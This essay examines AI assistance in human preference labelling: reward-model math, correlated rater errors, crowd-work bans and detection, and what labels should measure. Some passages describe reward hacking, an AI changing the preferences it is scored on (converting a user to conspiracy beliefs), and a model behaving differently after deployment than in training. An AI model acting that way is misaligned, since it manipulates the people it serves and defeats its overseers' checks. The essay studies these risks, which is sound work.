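# Forbidding, Disclosing and Modeling AI Assistance in Human Preference Judgments

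## Preference labels and the kinds of AI help a rater can use

Companies that build AI assistants pay people, called raters, to compare the assistants' answers. A rater reads a question and two answers and chooses the better one, and the record of that choice is a preference label. Raters work at a computer, where they can easily open a chatbot that could choose for them, and some of them do. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a comparison task whose organisers imposed a strict ban after they caught an annotator using a chatbot in the pilot. A developer can forbid such help, allow it if the rater declares it, or build it into the rating tool. The choice matters because developers use the labels to train new models and to find out which of two finished models people like more.

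### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Suppose a user who takes lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, asks an assistant whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore back. Answer A is a short, confident yes. Answer B is longer and says that an occasional dose is usually fine, but regular use can raise blood pressure and strain the kidneys, so the user should ask a pharmacist. A rater picks B, and the dataset gains one entry containing the question (the prompt), the preferred answer and the rejected answer.

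Many projects collect a little more than this. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset of about 40,000 comparisons from the chip maker NVIDIA, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had raters choose among six grades, from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, and justify their choice in a sentence or two. Even so, a preference label is weaker evidence than the answer key to an arithmetic problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such labels as "judgments made under instructions, cultural context, time pressure, and possible ambiguity", and notes that a rater may reward a wrong answer for sounding confident, which could easily happen with Answer A.

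No developer can pay a person to judge every answer that a model produces during training, so developers train a stand-in. This is the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula of 1952, which *Users as Annotators* (2025) gives in its plainest form. If r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, then

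P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave the rater's choice. If B leads by 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose B and 1.31 if the rater chose A. Only the difference counts, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, so adding 100 to both scores changes nothing, and a score has no meaning by itself.

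The formula has terms only for the two answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists its assumptions, including that preferences are independent across pairs and don't depend on the individual annotator, and adds that these are often violated in practice. AI help can violate them. If 60 of 100 raters, working alone, choose answer B, the formula puts B ahead by 0.41. If the same chatbot advises all 100 and 80 choose B, the lead becomes 1.39. In the reward model, the whole increase counts as higher quality in answer B. That may be correct if the chatbot told the raters about the kidney risk and they had not known of it, but it is a mistake if the chatbot just favours long and cautious answers.

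In the last step, developers use the reward model to train another model. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard procedure, in which the model in training writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the model in training towards answers that score higher. A penalty keeps it close to its starting point, because otherwise it tends to drift into poor or unnatural text that happens to score well, a failure known as reward hacking. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025), developers also use reward models to select training data and to pick the best of several candidate answers before a user sees one. After training, raters compare the new model's answers with the old one's. A chatbot that influences raters can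 therefore affect both the training and the test that is supposed to check it.

### Several raters on one question

Individual raters make mistakes, so developers commonly ask several people to judge the same pair and take the majority verdict. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) used at least three raters per pair and did not let them declare a tie. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked people to check facts in AI-written sentences. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority of five or six ratings was right 80.6%.

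The reason is the Condorcet jury theorem. If each of three raters is right with probability p and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³, or about 78% when p = 70%. If the three always make the same errors, the majority is right only 70% of the time, so the second and third raters add nothing. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) derives both limits and reports a case near the second, in which three AI models made stock-trading calls with almost perfectly correlated errors. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected if the errors had been independent.

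Majority voting assumes that raters' *errors* have no common cause. Raters may still all prefer answer B because it is better, but a chatbot that they all consult is a common cause of error. The chatbot may well be more accurate than they are, in which case the majority improves, but the vote is then as reliable as the chatbot, and the developer will misjudge how much confidence it deserves. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives that confidence as 1 / (1 + (q/p)^d), where p is the chance that a rater is right, q the chance that a rater is wrong, and d the winning margin. For raters who are right 70% of the time, a vote of three to nil deserves 93% confidence. This figure does not hold if all three pasted the question into the same chatbot, because the developer has then counted one opinion three times.

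Most real panels lie somewhere between these limits. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measures where a panel lies with a formula from survey statistics, in which k raters whose errors have an average correlation of φ are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent raters. Kohli had nine AI models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right on 72% of items, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. By the same measure, the human annotators on this and two similar datasets were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent raters, so people are not fully independent either. People who consult a model will not copy all of its errors, but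 the formula still applies to them. For example, three raters with an error correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.5 independent raters.

Agreement between raters, which developers use as a check on quality, has the same weakness. The simplest measure is the share of items on which two raters give the same label; Lee and colleagues cite 73–77% for a well-known set of summary comparisons. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. The correction can be large. Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyAlign*, asked raters whether AI-written messages leaked private details or omitted relevant ones. The raters agreed on omissions 75.8% of the time, but they marked so few that two people marking at random at the same rate would have agreed about 72% of the time, so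 kappa was only 0.12.

Kappa corrects for agreement by chance but not for agreement that comes from a shared source. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed with one another on nearly 80% of comparisons, and AI models agreed with one another on more than 90%. Raters who all followed one model would agree about as often as the models did, and would look like an unusually good team on a quality report.

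### Kinds of help, from translation to a finished verdict

A rater can get very different kinds of help from an AI. The table lists them in order of how much of the verdict each one already contains, using the ibuprofen question as the example.

| Kind of help | What the rater gets | What the rater still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Translation and grammar correction | Both answers in the rater's first language, or cleaner wording for the written justification | Everything about the merits of the answers |
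| Web search | A list of pages on ibuprofen and lisinopril | Which pages to trust and what follows from them |
| Selected evidence | Two or three quotations that a model picked from such pages | Whether the quotations settle the matter |
| A critique of the answers | A note that answer A leaves out the kidney risk | How much the flaw matters |
| A suggested verdict | "B is better", perhaps with a confidence figure | Whether to accept it |
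| Handing over the judgment | A winner, which the rater enters as it stands | Nothing |

These kinds of help overlap. A translation can turn a clumsy answer into a fluent one. Evidence can steer a rater as firmly as a verdict if a model quotes only the passages about kidney damage and omits the one about occasional doses. Tamber and colleagues used help that falls between evidence and critique. It listed the details in each message and noted which appeared in only one of the two, but did not include an opinion on whether any were private.

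Actual influence also does not always follow this order. Jain and colleagues showed different groups of raters different parts of one fact-checking assistant's output: search results, quotations, reasoning, a verdict, and a confidence figure. Wrong verdicts significantly misled raters when they came with reasoning or a confidence figure, but not when they were shown alone.

### Labels made by a model alone

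In the last row of the table, a model chooses the label and a person submits it. Developers also openly collect labels from models without a rater, a method they call AI feedback. Lee and colleagues gave a model the instructions, the text and two candidate answers, and measured the probabilities it assigned to "1" and "2" as the next word. This gives a graded label such as 60/40. They ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results, since models often favour a position. The smallest model they tried chose the same position in both orders for 56% of pairs.

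Lee and colleagues compared models trained on AI and human preference labels with a baseline that had learned to summarise from example summaries but had not been trained on preference labels. Human judges preferred summaries from a model further trained on AI labels to the baseline's 71% of the time, against 73% for a model further trained on human labels. They rated these two models equal when they compared them directly. Lee and colleagues estimated that the AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. The AI labels matched human choices in 78% of summary comparisons, slightly above the 73–77% at which people match each other, but this comparison favours the AI labeller because it was tested only on pairs where the human raters had been confident. The labels came from PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, and current models are much stronger.

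AI labels can be useful, but the objection to a rater who secretly hands the work to an AI is that the developer has paid for a person's judgment and will treat the label as one. A developer who makes AI labels knows which model produced them and can allow for its biases, such as GPT-4's known tendency to favor its own answers, which Wang and colleagues mention. When AI labels are disclosed, a developer can also keep them separate from human ones. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) put human-verified labels in a "gold" set and model-made labels in a "silver" one, trained reward models on the silver set and checked them against the gold. A hidden AI label in the gold set would undermine that check.

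### Relying too much and too little

Raters over-rely on AI help when they follow wrong advice and so judge worse than they would have without it, and they under-rely when they ignore advice that is right. Suppose a chatbot recommends answer A, which carelessly says yes, when answer B is better. A rater who chooses A but would have chosen B alone has over-relied. A rater who would have chosen A anyway makes the same mistake, but the chatbot did not cause it.

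Not all researchers make that distinction. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) counts every acceptance of a faulty AI draft as over-reliance. This is easy to measure, but it includes people who would have missed the fault without help. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), which studies the review of court cases, counts only instances where assisted people followed wrong advice and unassisted people had judged correctly. Jain and colleagues likewise compare the accuracy of assisted and unassisted raters on items the assistant got wrong. The stricter definition is the useful one here, but it requires some labels from people who had no help. High uptake (the share of AI suggestions that raters adopt) is little evidence of over-reliance on its own, because raters should adopt good suggestions.

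Both terms also assume that one answer is right, which is reasonable for drug safety. If answers A and B differed only in warmth of tone, it would be much less clear what counts as "wrong" help. That would depend on whether the label should record what the rater prefers now or what the rater would prefer after learning more.

### Three policies

A developer can **forbid** all AI help. Wang and colleagues encouraged their raters to search the internet but prohibited tools built on large language models, such as chatbots. Under that rule, the rater in the example may look up ibuprofen and lisinopril but may not ask a chatbot about them. If everyone complies, every label is free of chatbot advice, and the developer can interpret votes and agreement as usual. However, the developer has to trust raters to report their own compliance, and those who break the rule have good reason to hide it.

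A developer can instead **permit help that the rater declares**. Liu and colleagues partly followed this approach by letting annotators use search engines, general chatbots and specialised models for mathematics or code. Their rules said that "full reliance on LLMs for labeling is strictly prohibited" and held the annotator responsible for the final judgment. They still call the result "human annotation". Under declared assistance, raters must also report what help they relied on for each label. If they report truthfully, an analyst can distinguish a rater who checked one fact from one who asked an AI to pick the better response.

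The third policy is to **supply the help and log it**. Tamber and colleagues built the help into the rating page. Raters submitted their labels, their preference and a written explanation before the page showed them the AI's comparison, and they could then revise anything before saving. Such a tool can give every rater the same help and record the exact text shown, along with the rater's choices before and after seeing it. It cannot log a rater's use of a second chatbot on their phone, so a developer who supplies help must still either forbid outside tools or ask raters to declare them.

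## What bans and permissions look like in practice

Firms that hire raters mostly forbid outside AI help, and some dismiss people for using it. The most detailed account so far is *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), which the technology news site 404 Media published in September. It concerns contractors who work to improve OpenAI's models, in some cases by reading real ChatGPT conversations and rating the answers. According to an internal document that Cox obtained, the projects can include more than ten thousand contractors.

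### Dismissals on OpenAI projects

Some of these contractors are reviewers, who check the others' work and look for signs of AI use. Under their written instructions, which Cox quotes, reviewers may not use AI to review work or write feedback, and the ban covers AI translation and Grammarly, a writing assistant. They may not use AI detectors either, on the ground that detectors are unreliable. Instead, they are told to look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and work finished very quickly, and to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". They must not tell a contractor what made them suspicious, since that would make AI use easier to hide.

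The rule against Grammarly and translation bans even the mildest kinds of help, which offer no opinion about the answers. It is hard on reviewers who are not writing in their first language. It may still be practical, because an AI-like style can help identify cheating only if honest reviewers don't also run their comments through an AI.

Much of the story rests on Cox's interviews with three anonymous contractors, who were not permitted to talk to the press. All three said that reviewers may not use AI, and two said that people had lost their jobs or been removed from projects for using it. One said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands, which is only an impression. Another admitted using AI and showed Cox what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. This is good evidence that dismissals happen, but it doesn't show what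 share of labels had AI help.

Two of the three contractors worked for Mercor, a company that hires experts for AI training. A Mercor spokesperson told Cox, "Our contracts strictly prohibit the use of LLMs [large language models] to complete projects", and said the company immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

Cox interviewed a fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various companies and had taken a different shortcut, either choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. Those labels would satisfy any ban on AI, but they are worse than most chatbots' choices.

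### The written rules

Mercor's published *LLM Usage Policy* is milder than the company's statement to Cox. It lets workers use a chatbot to correct grammar and lightly adjust phrasing, as long as the ideas and structure are their own. It forbids using one to evaluate model responses, write justifications or predict what code will do. Mercor explains that many prompts are designed to fool even the best models, and that it wants the worker's own reasoning.

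Other firms set different limits. Handshake's *Original Work and Prohibition on Usage of LLMs Policy* applies to the "fellows" it recruits for AI laboratories, and Outlier's *Community Guidelines* cover all the work platforms of the data company Scale AI. Mindrift sells human-written material to AI developers. Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk are older marketplaces that serve researchers as well as companies. Prolific's rule is in *Can I use AI assistance tools in my submission?*, and Mechanical Turk's is in its *Participation Agreement*. The table compares the firms' terms on two kinds of help.

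| Firm | AI correction of grammar | AI opinion on which answer is better | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | Allowed | Forbidden | None in the policy |
| Handshake | Forbidden | Forbidden | Its own platform, and tools it authorises in writing |
| Outlier | Forbidden, like all third-party tools | Forbidden | Tools that an administrator specifically requires |
| Mindrift | No separate rule | Forbidden | Tasks that explicitly allow AI |
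| Prolific | No separate rule | Forbidden | Studies in which the researcher asks for an AI tool |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk | No separate rule | Forbidden as a substitute for the worker's judgment | None for judgments |

Mindrift would let a rater with the ibuprofen question research the two drugs online. Outlier forbids "third-party materials or tools", so even a web search seems to break its rules unless the project requires one. The Mechanical Turk agreement is the loosest. It doesn't seem written with chatbots in mind, and it prohibits "robots, scripts, or other automated methods" only as a replacement for human judgment. A worker who read a chatbot's critique of answer A and then made up their own mind could argue that they had complied. Mechanical Turk is also becoming less important, since it closed to new customers on July 30, 2026, according to its *Acceptable Use Policy*.

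None of the six firms lets raters use any AI they like as long as they disclose it. Mercor's wording comes closest. Its *Account Security and Conduct* prohibits "undisclosed AI use" for substantive content, which might suggest that disclosed use is acceptable, but the usage policy forbids workers from using AI to evaluate model responses even if they disclose it.

Workers who admit to using AI can lose their pay or their access to work. Mercor may reduce or reverse payment, remove the worker from a project or suspend their access to the platform. Mindrift may cancel payments and ban the person permanently. Handshake suspends payment as soon as it believes someone used a language model, and pays nothing for the work if it concludes that they did. Its fellows must keep drafts, notes and other preparatory material for 90 days in case Handshake asks for them. These records could protect an honest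 writer, but a rater who read two answers and chose one may have no notes to show.

Some firms have a privacy reason for these bans, separate from label quality. iMerit's *AI Training & Integrity*, guidance from another data firm, warns workers that clients strictly forbid entering client data into language models because this could expose private details. This risk applies to projects like OpenAI's, where the prompts come from real users and can include personal information. A rater who pasted such a conversation into an outside chatbot would leak it, however good the resulting label, and disclosing the help afterwards would not undo the leak.

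### A field test of bans

Workers do not always follow rules about AI use. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies run on Prolific in 2023. In the first, 161 workers summarised scientific abstracts and received no instructions about AI. A classifier trained to separate human from AI summaries estimated AI use at about a third. It flagged 55% of the summaries from workers who had pasted text and only 9% from those who had not. Because the classifier had no data on pasting, this is some evidence that it worked.

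The second study tested ways of preventing AI use. The researchers randomly assigned 720 workers to nine conditions, each combining one of three instructions with one of three page designs. Workers were asked directly not to use AI, asked indirectly to summarise "in your own words", or given no such request. They saw the abstract as an image, on a page with copying and pasting disabled, or with no obstacle to copying. The estimated rate of AI use was 27.6% with no request and no obstacle, and 15.9% with a direct request and an image, a reduction of 42%. The indirect request had no significant effect on the classifier's estimates.

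These figures do not apply directly to preference labels. Summarising a scientific abstract is laborious, so a chatbot saves a lot of time, whereas choosing between two short answers may take a minute. Raters are more tempted to use a chatbot when the answers are long or when they must write a justification. Chatbots have also become far better since 2023 and easier to use without copying and pasting, so the same obstacles may now be less effective. Veselovsky and colleagues expected their estimates to become outdated quickly.

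The remaining 15.9% would still matter in a preference project. Suppose three raters judge each pair, and each independently has a 15.9% chance of secretly using AI. At least one rater would use it on about 41% of pairs, and at least two, enough to decide a majority vote, would use it on about 7%. The developer would count those labels as unassisted.

Asking workers afterwards reveals some of this use, but not all of it. Veselovsky and colleagues used a second set of clues, designed to flag only very likely cases, to identify 31 workers. Only 11 of them admitted using ChatGPT for the task. Another 31 workers whom these clues had missed also admitted it.

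Bans can make that problem worse. Veselovsky and colleagues point out that workers under a strict rule may be less willing to admit breaking it, and that disabling copy and paste removes one of the best signs of AI use. They also found that the direct request lowered the quality of summaries. Workers who received it kept fewer of the abstracts' essential keywords, even in summaries that the classifier judged to be human. The researchers suspect that these workers avoided reusing phrases from the abstract, perhaps for fear of looking like a chatbot. Raters who write justifications under suspicion might do something similar.

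### Policing a click

A firm that forbids AI help needs a way to detect it, and most of the available clues come from writing. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants in mid-2025 and flagged those who pasted text or typed too few keys for the length of their answers. This check suits written answers but not preference labels, which take one click whether or not the rater has just read a chatbot's verdict on a phone.

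Prolific's own checks have the same gap. Its guide for researchers, *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study?*, describes two automated checks. One looks for bots that complete a study without a person, and it works on all question types. The other looks for people who use a chatbot, through signs such as pasting and switching tabs, but it covers only free-text questions. Prolific says in *What are authenticity checks?* that 0.6% of genuine submissions are wrongly flagged. That rate is reassuring for honest participants, but it doesn't measure how many assisted labels get through.

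The second check also conflicts with the common compromise of allowing web searches but banning chatbots. Prolific advises researchers to leave the check off when participants need to look things up, because searching involves the same pasting and tab-switching as cheating. The check therefore could not enforce NVIDIA's rule for its HelpSteer3 raters, which encouraged web searches and prohibited chatbots.

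Mercor instead monitors the worker's computer with software that takes periodic screenshots and records other activity while the timer runs. A screenshot might show an open chatbot window beside a comparison task, which no analysis of the label could reveal. Workers lose some privacy, and they can evade the monitoring by using a second device.

Prolific also recommends a simpler measure: telling participants that AI is not allowed and explaining why. The company believes that most participants want to do good work and need to know what that means in a particular study. This seems especially useful for raters, since "use your own judgment" is ambiguous to someone who believes that a chatbot's facts improve their judgment.

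### What researchers do with suspect data

Researchers who collect their own data have been more willing than the data firms to keep assisted material. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. They were recruited through social media, mailing lists, personal contacts and emails to researchers who had published on crowdsourcing (paying many people online for small tasks). Most worked on language technology or in nearby fields. Nine respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

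A hundred of the 155 had run studies that collected written answers from crowd workers, and 44 of those had seen AI use in their data. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had seen it, which suggests that some of the others had missed it. Almost all of the 44 had expected the problem, and most had taken precautions, usually a warning.

The 44 could give more than one answer about what they did with the affected data:

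| Treatment of the data | Share of the 44 researchers |
|---|---|
| Excluded it | 56.8% |
| Kept it with a flag | 27.3% |
| Set it aside for separate analysis | 25.0% |
| Kept it without any special treatment | 13.6% |

The last row covers only six people, but it is the worst outcome for anyone who later reuses the data, because they can't tell which answers were AI-assisted. Flagging those answers or analyzing them separately preserves more information than excluding them, but the value of doing so depends on how reliable the flags are. These researchers mostly identified AI use by writing style and unusually fast completion. Nine of the 44 had better evidence because workers had voluntarily disclosed their AI use. Only one had explicitly allowed AI.

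Respondents' opinions about what should be acceptable were more permissive than the firms' terms. Velutharambath and colleagues sorted 120 written answers. In 11.7%, the respondent said that AI use is never acceptable, often because a researcher who is satisfied with AI output doesn't need crowdworkers. Another 50.8% described situations in which some help might be acceptable, and a further 33.3% approved of it in studies about AI use. Respondents most often accepted help with editing or grammar, which 22 people mentioned. Ten mentioned factual or non-subjective tasks, and ten mentioned work in which people check a model's draft.

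The survey is limited evidence about preference labels because it asked about free text, not choices between two answers, although 58 of the 100 experienced respondents had used crowd workers to evaluate model outputs. Respondents also chose to take part, and people worried about AI use were probably more likely to do so. The 44% is the share of researchers who noticed the problem, so it doesn't measure how common the problem was among workers.

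Velutharambath and colleagues recommend strict limits on AI help where a study measures attitudes or personal experience. For factual tasks, they think controlled help can be reasonable if workers disclose it and researchers record what kind it was. The ibuprofen comparison involves both kinds of judgment. A rater can look up the kidney risk, but how much caution makes an answer better is partly a matter of taste.

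### Help from the company itself

A company can forbid outside chatbots and still give raters an AI tool of its own. Exceptions in the terms of Handshake, Outlier, Mindrift and Prolific allow this, but they don't show that anyone supplies such a tool, let alone one that helps raters choose between answers.

Labelbox, which makes labelling software and operates a network of raters called Alignerr, builds some AI help into its editor. Its *New AI-powered code and grammar critic improve quality and efficiency* (2024) describes AI critics that suggest corrections when raters write or rewrite responses. Handshake prohibits raters from getting roughly the same grammar help from outside tools. Labelbox also offers a critic that scores finished labels, including preference labels, but only a workspace administrator can run it and see its feedback, so it checks raters' work without advising them.

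OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) is the clearest statement from a leading laboratory about giving human trainers AI assistance. OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to critique ChatGPT's answers and point out errors in its code. People who reviewed code with these critiques outperformed people without them 60% of the time. OpenAI said it was beginning to build similar models into its labelling process, to give its trainers "explicit AI assistance". Jain and colleagues tested Google DeepMind's fact-checking assistant on raters, but that was an experiment and is not evidence of what the company's production raters use.

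OpenAI is the closest known case of a company that both provides AI help to its labellers and forbids them from using their own. It announced in 2024 that it would supply AI help, and in 2026 contractors on its projects were losing their jobs for using other AI tools. The two policies are compatible because OpenAI can log the use of its own critic model and keep users' conversations private, but can do neither when a contractor secretly uses another chatbot. It is unclear whether tools like CriticGPT ever became a regular part of OpenAI's labelling, or whether any of the dismissed contractors had one.

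## Arguments about what a preference label should measure

By default, all six firms forbid raters from asking a chatbot which answer is better, while OpenAI has built AI critics for its own labellers. Either policy can be right, depending on what the developer wants a label to measure. The developer may want the rater's *own preference*, which is what the rater would choose now without AI help, or the rater's *informed preference*, which is what the rater would choose after learning the relevant facts. The developer may also want to know which answer is *correct*.

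### An example of each target

Suppose a user asks for a wedding toast and gets one funny draft and one sentimental one. If the developer wants to know which draft people like, no fact could prove a rater wrong for preferring the funny one. A chatbot's verdict could only push raters away from their own taste, so the developer should forbid them from asking for one. Even a translation could change a rater's preference by spoiling the jokes.

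In the ibuprofen question, by contrast, a rater may like answer A because it is short, then change their mind on learning about the kidney risk. The developer learns little from the first choice about what people who take lisinopril would want. A chatbot's verdict would not help much either, because people still have to decide how much extra reading the caution is worth. The best policy here is to tell the rater about the kidney risk, log that this was done, and let the rater choose.

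When two answers give different totals for the same tax return, at most one is right, no matter who is judging. If seeing an AI verdict helps raters pick the right one more often, the developer should supply it. If the AI alone picks correctly more often than raters who see its verdict, the developer doesn't need the raters.

A preference label does not show why the rater chose an answer. A rater who picks answer B to a question about two drugs may like its tone, may have weighed the risk, or may have looked up the drugs. Clear instructions help, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the training method, lists as an open question whether professional raters who are told to follow a set of preferences do so or fall back on their own values. Much of the disagreement about AI help comes from people making different assumptions about what a label should measure.

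### People as the source of human values

The simplest argument for a ban is that people have the last word on what they want, and a chatbot's advice puts the chatbot's leanings into the label. A developer who wants to learn what people want should therefore collect labels without advice. This argument works for the wedding toast, where the label should measure the rater's own preference, but fails for the tax return, because a rater has no special authority over whether a sum is correct. It is doubtful for the ibuprofen question, where the rater might be grateful for the advice.

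Some users care about this kind of authority. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that tries to influence users, and many of them wanted to make their own decisions. But they were describing AI assistants in general, not tools for raters.

Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind defended a version of the first premise in a forum post about rater assistance, describing humans as "definitionally" accurate about human values. A commenter named Charlie objected that people give different answers in different contexts and sometimes disagree with their own answers on reflection. Someone might even come to trust an AI's process over their own judgment, which would be paradoxical if people were always right about their values. Charlie also expected AI to become good at predicting what people would do in new situations, so no safety plan could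 rely on AI being ignorant about people.

Bridgers, replying for the authors, distinguished two kinds of accuracy. People can be *empirically* inaccurate about their values, for instance when short of time. But an action that no human would endorse, even under the best conditions, is *by definition* not in line with human values. Bridgers conceded that the word "accuracy" was misleading, and that the post could have called humans the source of information about human values. Getting that information might take deliberation, expert judgment, or AI help that counters human biases.

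Charlie agreed that people are the source but thought that trying to make them more accurate was doomed, because their conclusions depend on accidents such as what they have been reading, and because snap judgments may be an important part of being human. Charlie preferred to have AI learn a notion of human values that is robust to inconsistency and disagreement. Charlie also argued that a committee reviewing an AI's proposals is a physical system, so if an AI could predict its decisions accurately, the committee would not need to meet. In their last reply, the authors asked how anyone would know that the predictions were accurate. They thought people would have to keep checking, since values change and an AI could behave differently after deployment than in training.

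A weaker form of the premise still holds after this exchange. Both sides accept that people are the source of information about human values, but the DeepMind authors would let AI help people express those values. The weaker premise doesn't justify banning AI help from every label, but it is a good reason to keep some labels free of it, because people who check an AI's predictions while taking its advice are partly comparing the AI with itself.

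A more basic objection is that the rater may have no preference to protect. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, sort raters' responses into four types:

- A *genuine preference* tends to stay the same over time and across equivalent wordings.
- A *constructed preference* is one that the rater assembles on the spot from whatever seems important, so it may change with the context.
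- A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to click something.
- A *measurement artifact* comes from a flaw in the question or the page.

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters from existing data, this changed the majority judgment about harm for 18.6% of prompts. They accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and they worry most about value-laden questions.

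On such questions, raters may have no opinion for advice to override, but advice would not improve the labels. One way to detect a non-attitude is to ask the same question twice and see whether the answer changes. A rater who consulted the same chatbot both times would probably give the same answer, so the label would look like a genuine preference even though the rater had none.

Banning AI does not free raters from influence either. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) treats preference labels as survey measurements, which depend on the page that collects them as well as the person answering. Showing answer A on the left may win it extra votes, but the developer can cancel this out by swapping the sides. An AI adviser's bias is harder to cancel out, especially if the model being trained has the same bias.

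### A model that influences its own labels

Suppose the adviser is the model in training, or a closely related one. If raters sometimes follow its advice, and the developer trains on their labels as if the raters had worked unassisted, the model will move towards whatever it already favoured.

Suppose 40% of raters choose answer A without advice and 60% choose B. The model then recommends A. If everyone who chose A keeps that choice and 30% of those who chose B switch, A's share rises by 18 percentage points to 58%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, A's score relative to B rises from -0.41 to 0.32, so training moves the model towards A instead of away from it.

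The developer then uses the newly trained model as the adviser for a second round. What happens next depends on the raters and on how persuasive the new model is:

| Second round | Choose A before advice | Switch to A | Choose A after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| New raters, equally persuasive model | 40% | 30% of the other 60% | 58% |
| New raters, more persuasive model | 40% | 40% of the other 60% | 64% |
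| Same raters, who have kept their new views | 58% | 30% of the other 42% | 70.6% |

With new raters and an equally persuasive model, the distortion stays at 18 points each round, but it grows if the model becomes more persuasive or if raters carry its opinions into the next round. If raters carry its opinions over, support for B shrinks by 30% each round, and about 90% of raters would choose A after five rounds of advice. Even where the percentages hold steady, the model will write more answers like A, so later raters may see two versions of A and be unable to choose B.

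This arithmetic doesn't show that A is the worse answer. The 18 points could also come from people learning something. The argument is strongest when the label is meant to measure the rater's own preference, because any switch then distorts the label. If the label is meant to measure informed preference or correctness, the argument also depends on the premise that the advice is misleading. Using an unrelated model as the adviser would weaken the loop, but it wouldn't remove the 18 points.

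Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study the more general problem of an AI that can change the preferences it is supposed to satisfy. In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. Bob hates them at first and would score the first exposure −100, but it would make him a believer who scores each later exposure +100. If the AI maximises Bob's total score, judging each step by his preferences at the time, it will convert him whenever it has more than two steps.

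Judging every step by Bob's initial preferences would prevent the conversion. But if Bob had started as a believer, the same rule would have the AI keep showing him conspiracy theories, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. They compared eight rules for choosing which of a person's preferences should count. Every rule either led to undesirable influence or was so cautious that the AI would do nothing in many settings.

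An unassisted label is like a score Bob gives before the AI has influenced him, and an assisted label is like one he gives afterwards. Neither is automatically the right one. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same scores can fit a different story in which the influence seems desirable. For example, a person who learns to enjoy exercise also scores it badly at first and well later. The comparison with raters is limited because a developer need not train a rating tool to raise anyone's future scores, but it becomes much closer if the developer rewards the tool whenever raters agree with it.

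*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and that preferences are too changeable for a general assistant to aim at. An assistant should instead meet standards that suit its role, which the people with a stake in it should negotiate and agree on. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) takes up this critique and objects that current methods treat preferences as static and the same for everyone.

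The rater would then judge whether answer B is what a good assistant should say, regardless of which answer the rater likes. This is closer to judging correctness than preference, except that people set the standard. AI could help raters apply that standard to a long answer, but it would be more worrying if the AI also influenced the standard itself.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) keep preferences as the target and ask which kinds of influence on them are acceptable. They cite decades of evidence that asking about a preference can shape it. For example, people like a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than the equivalent death rate. Since some influence is unavoidable, Kanwal and Tran want preferences to change in ways that people endorse on reflection, that rest on good evidence and that limit manipulation. Telling raters about the kidney risk would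 probably meet these conditions. Wearing them down with fluent but empty arguments would not, even if it changed the same number of votes. The label would be the same in both cases, so a developer would need a record of what the tool showed to tell them apart.

### Variety among raters

Developers hire many raters partly because people differ in what they know and like. If sharing an AI assistant makes the raters' answers more alike, developers lose some of the benefit of hiring many.

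When labels are meant to measure correctness, AI help removes the independence between raters' errors that majority votes depend on. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found that raters with AI help corrected fewer of the AI's errors, even when their overall accuracy rose. Whether higher accuracy is worth leaving more of the AI's errors uncorrected depends on how often the AI is wrong and whether anything else would catch those errors.

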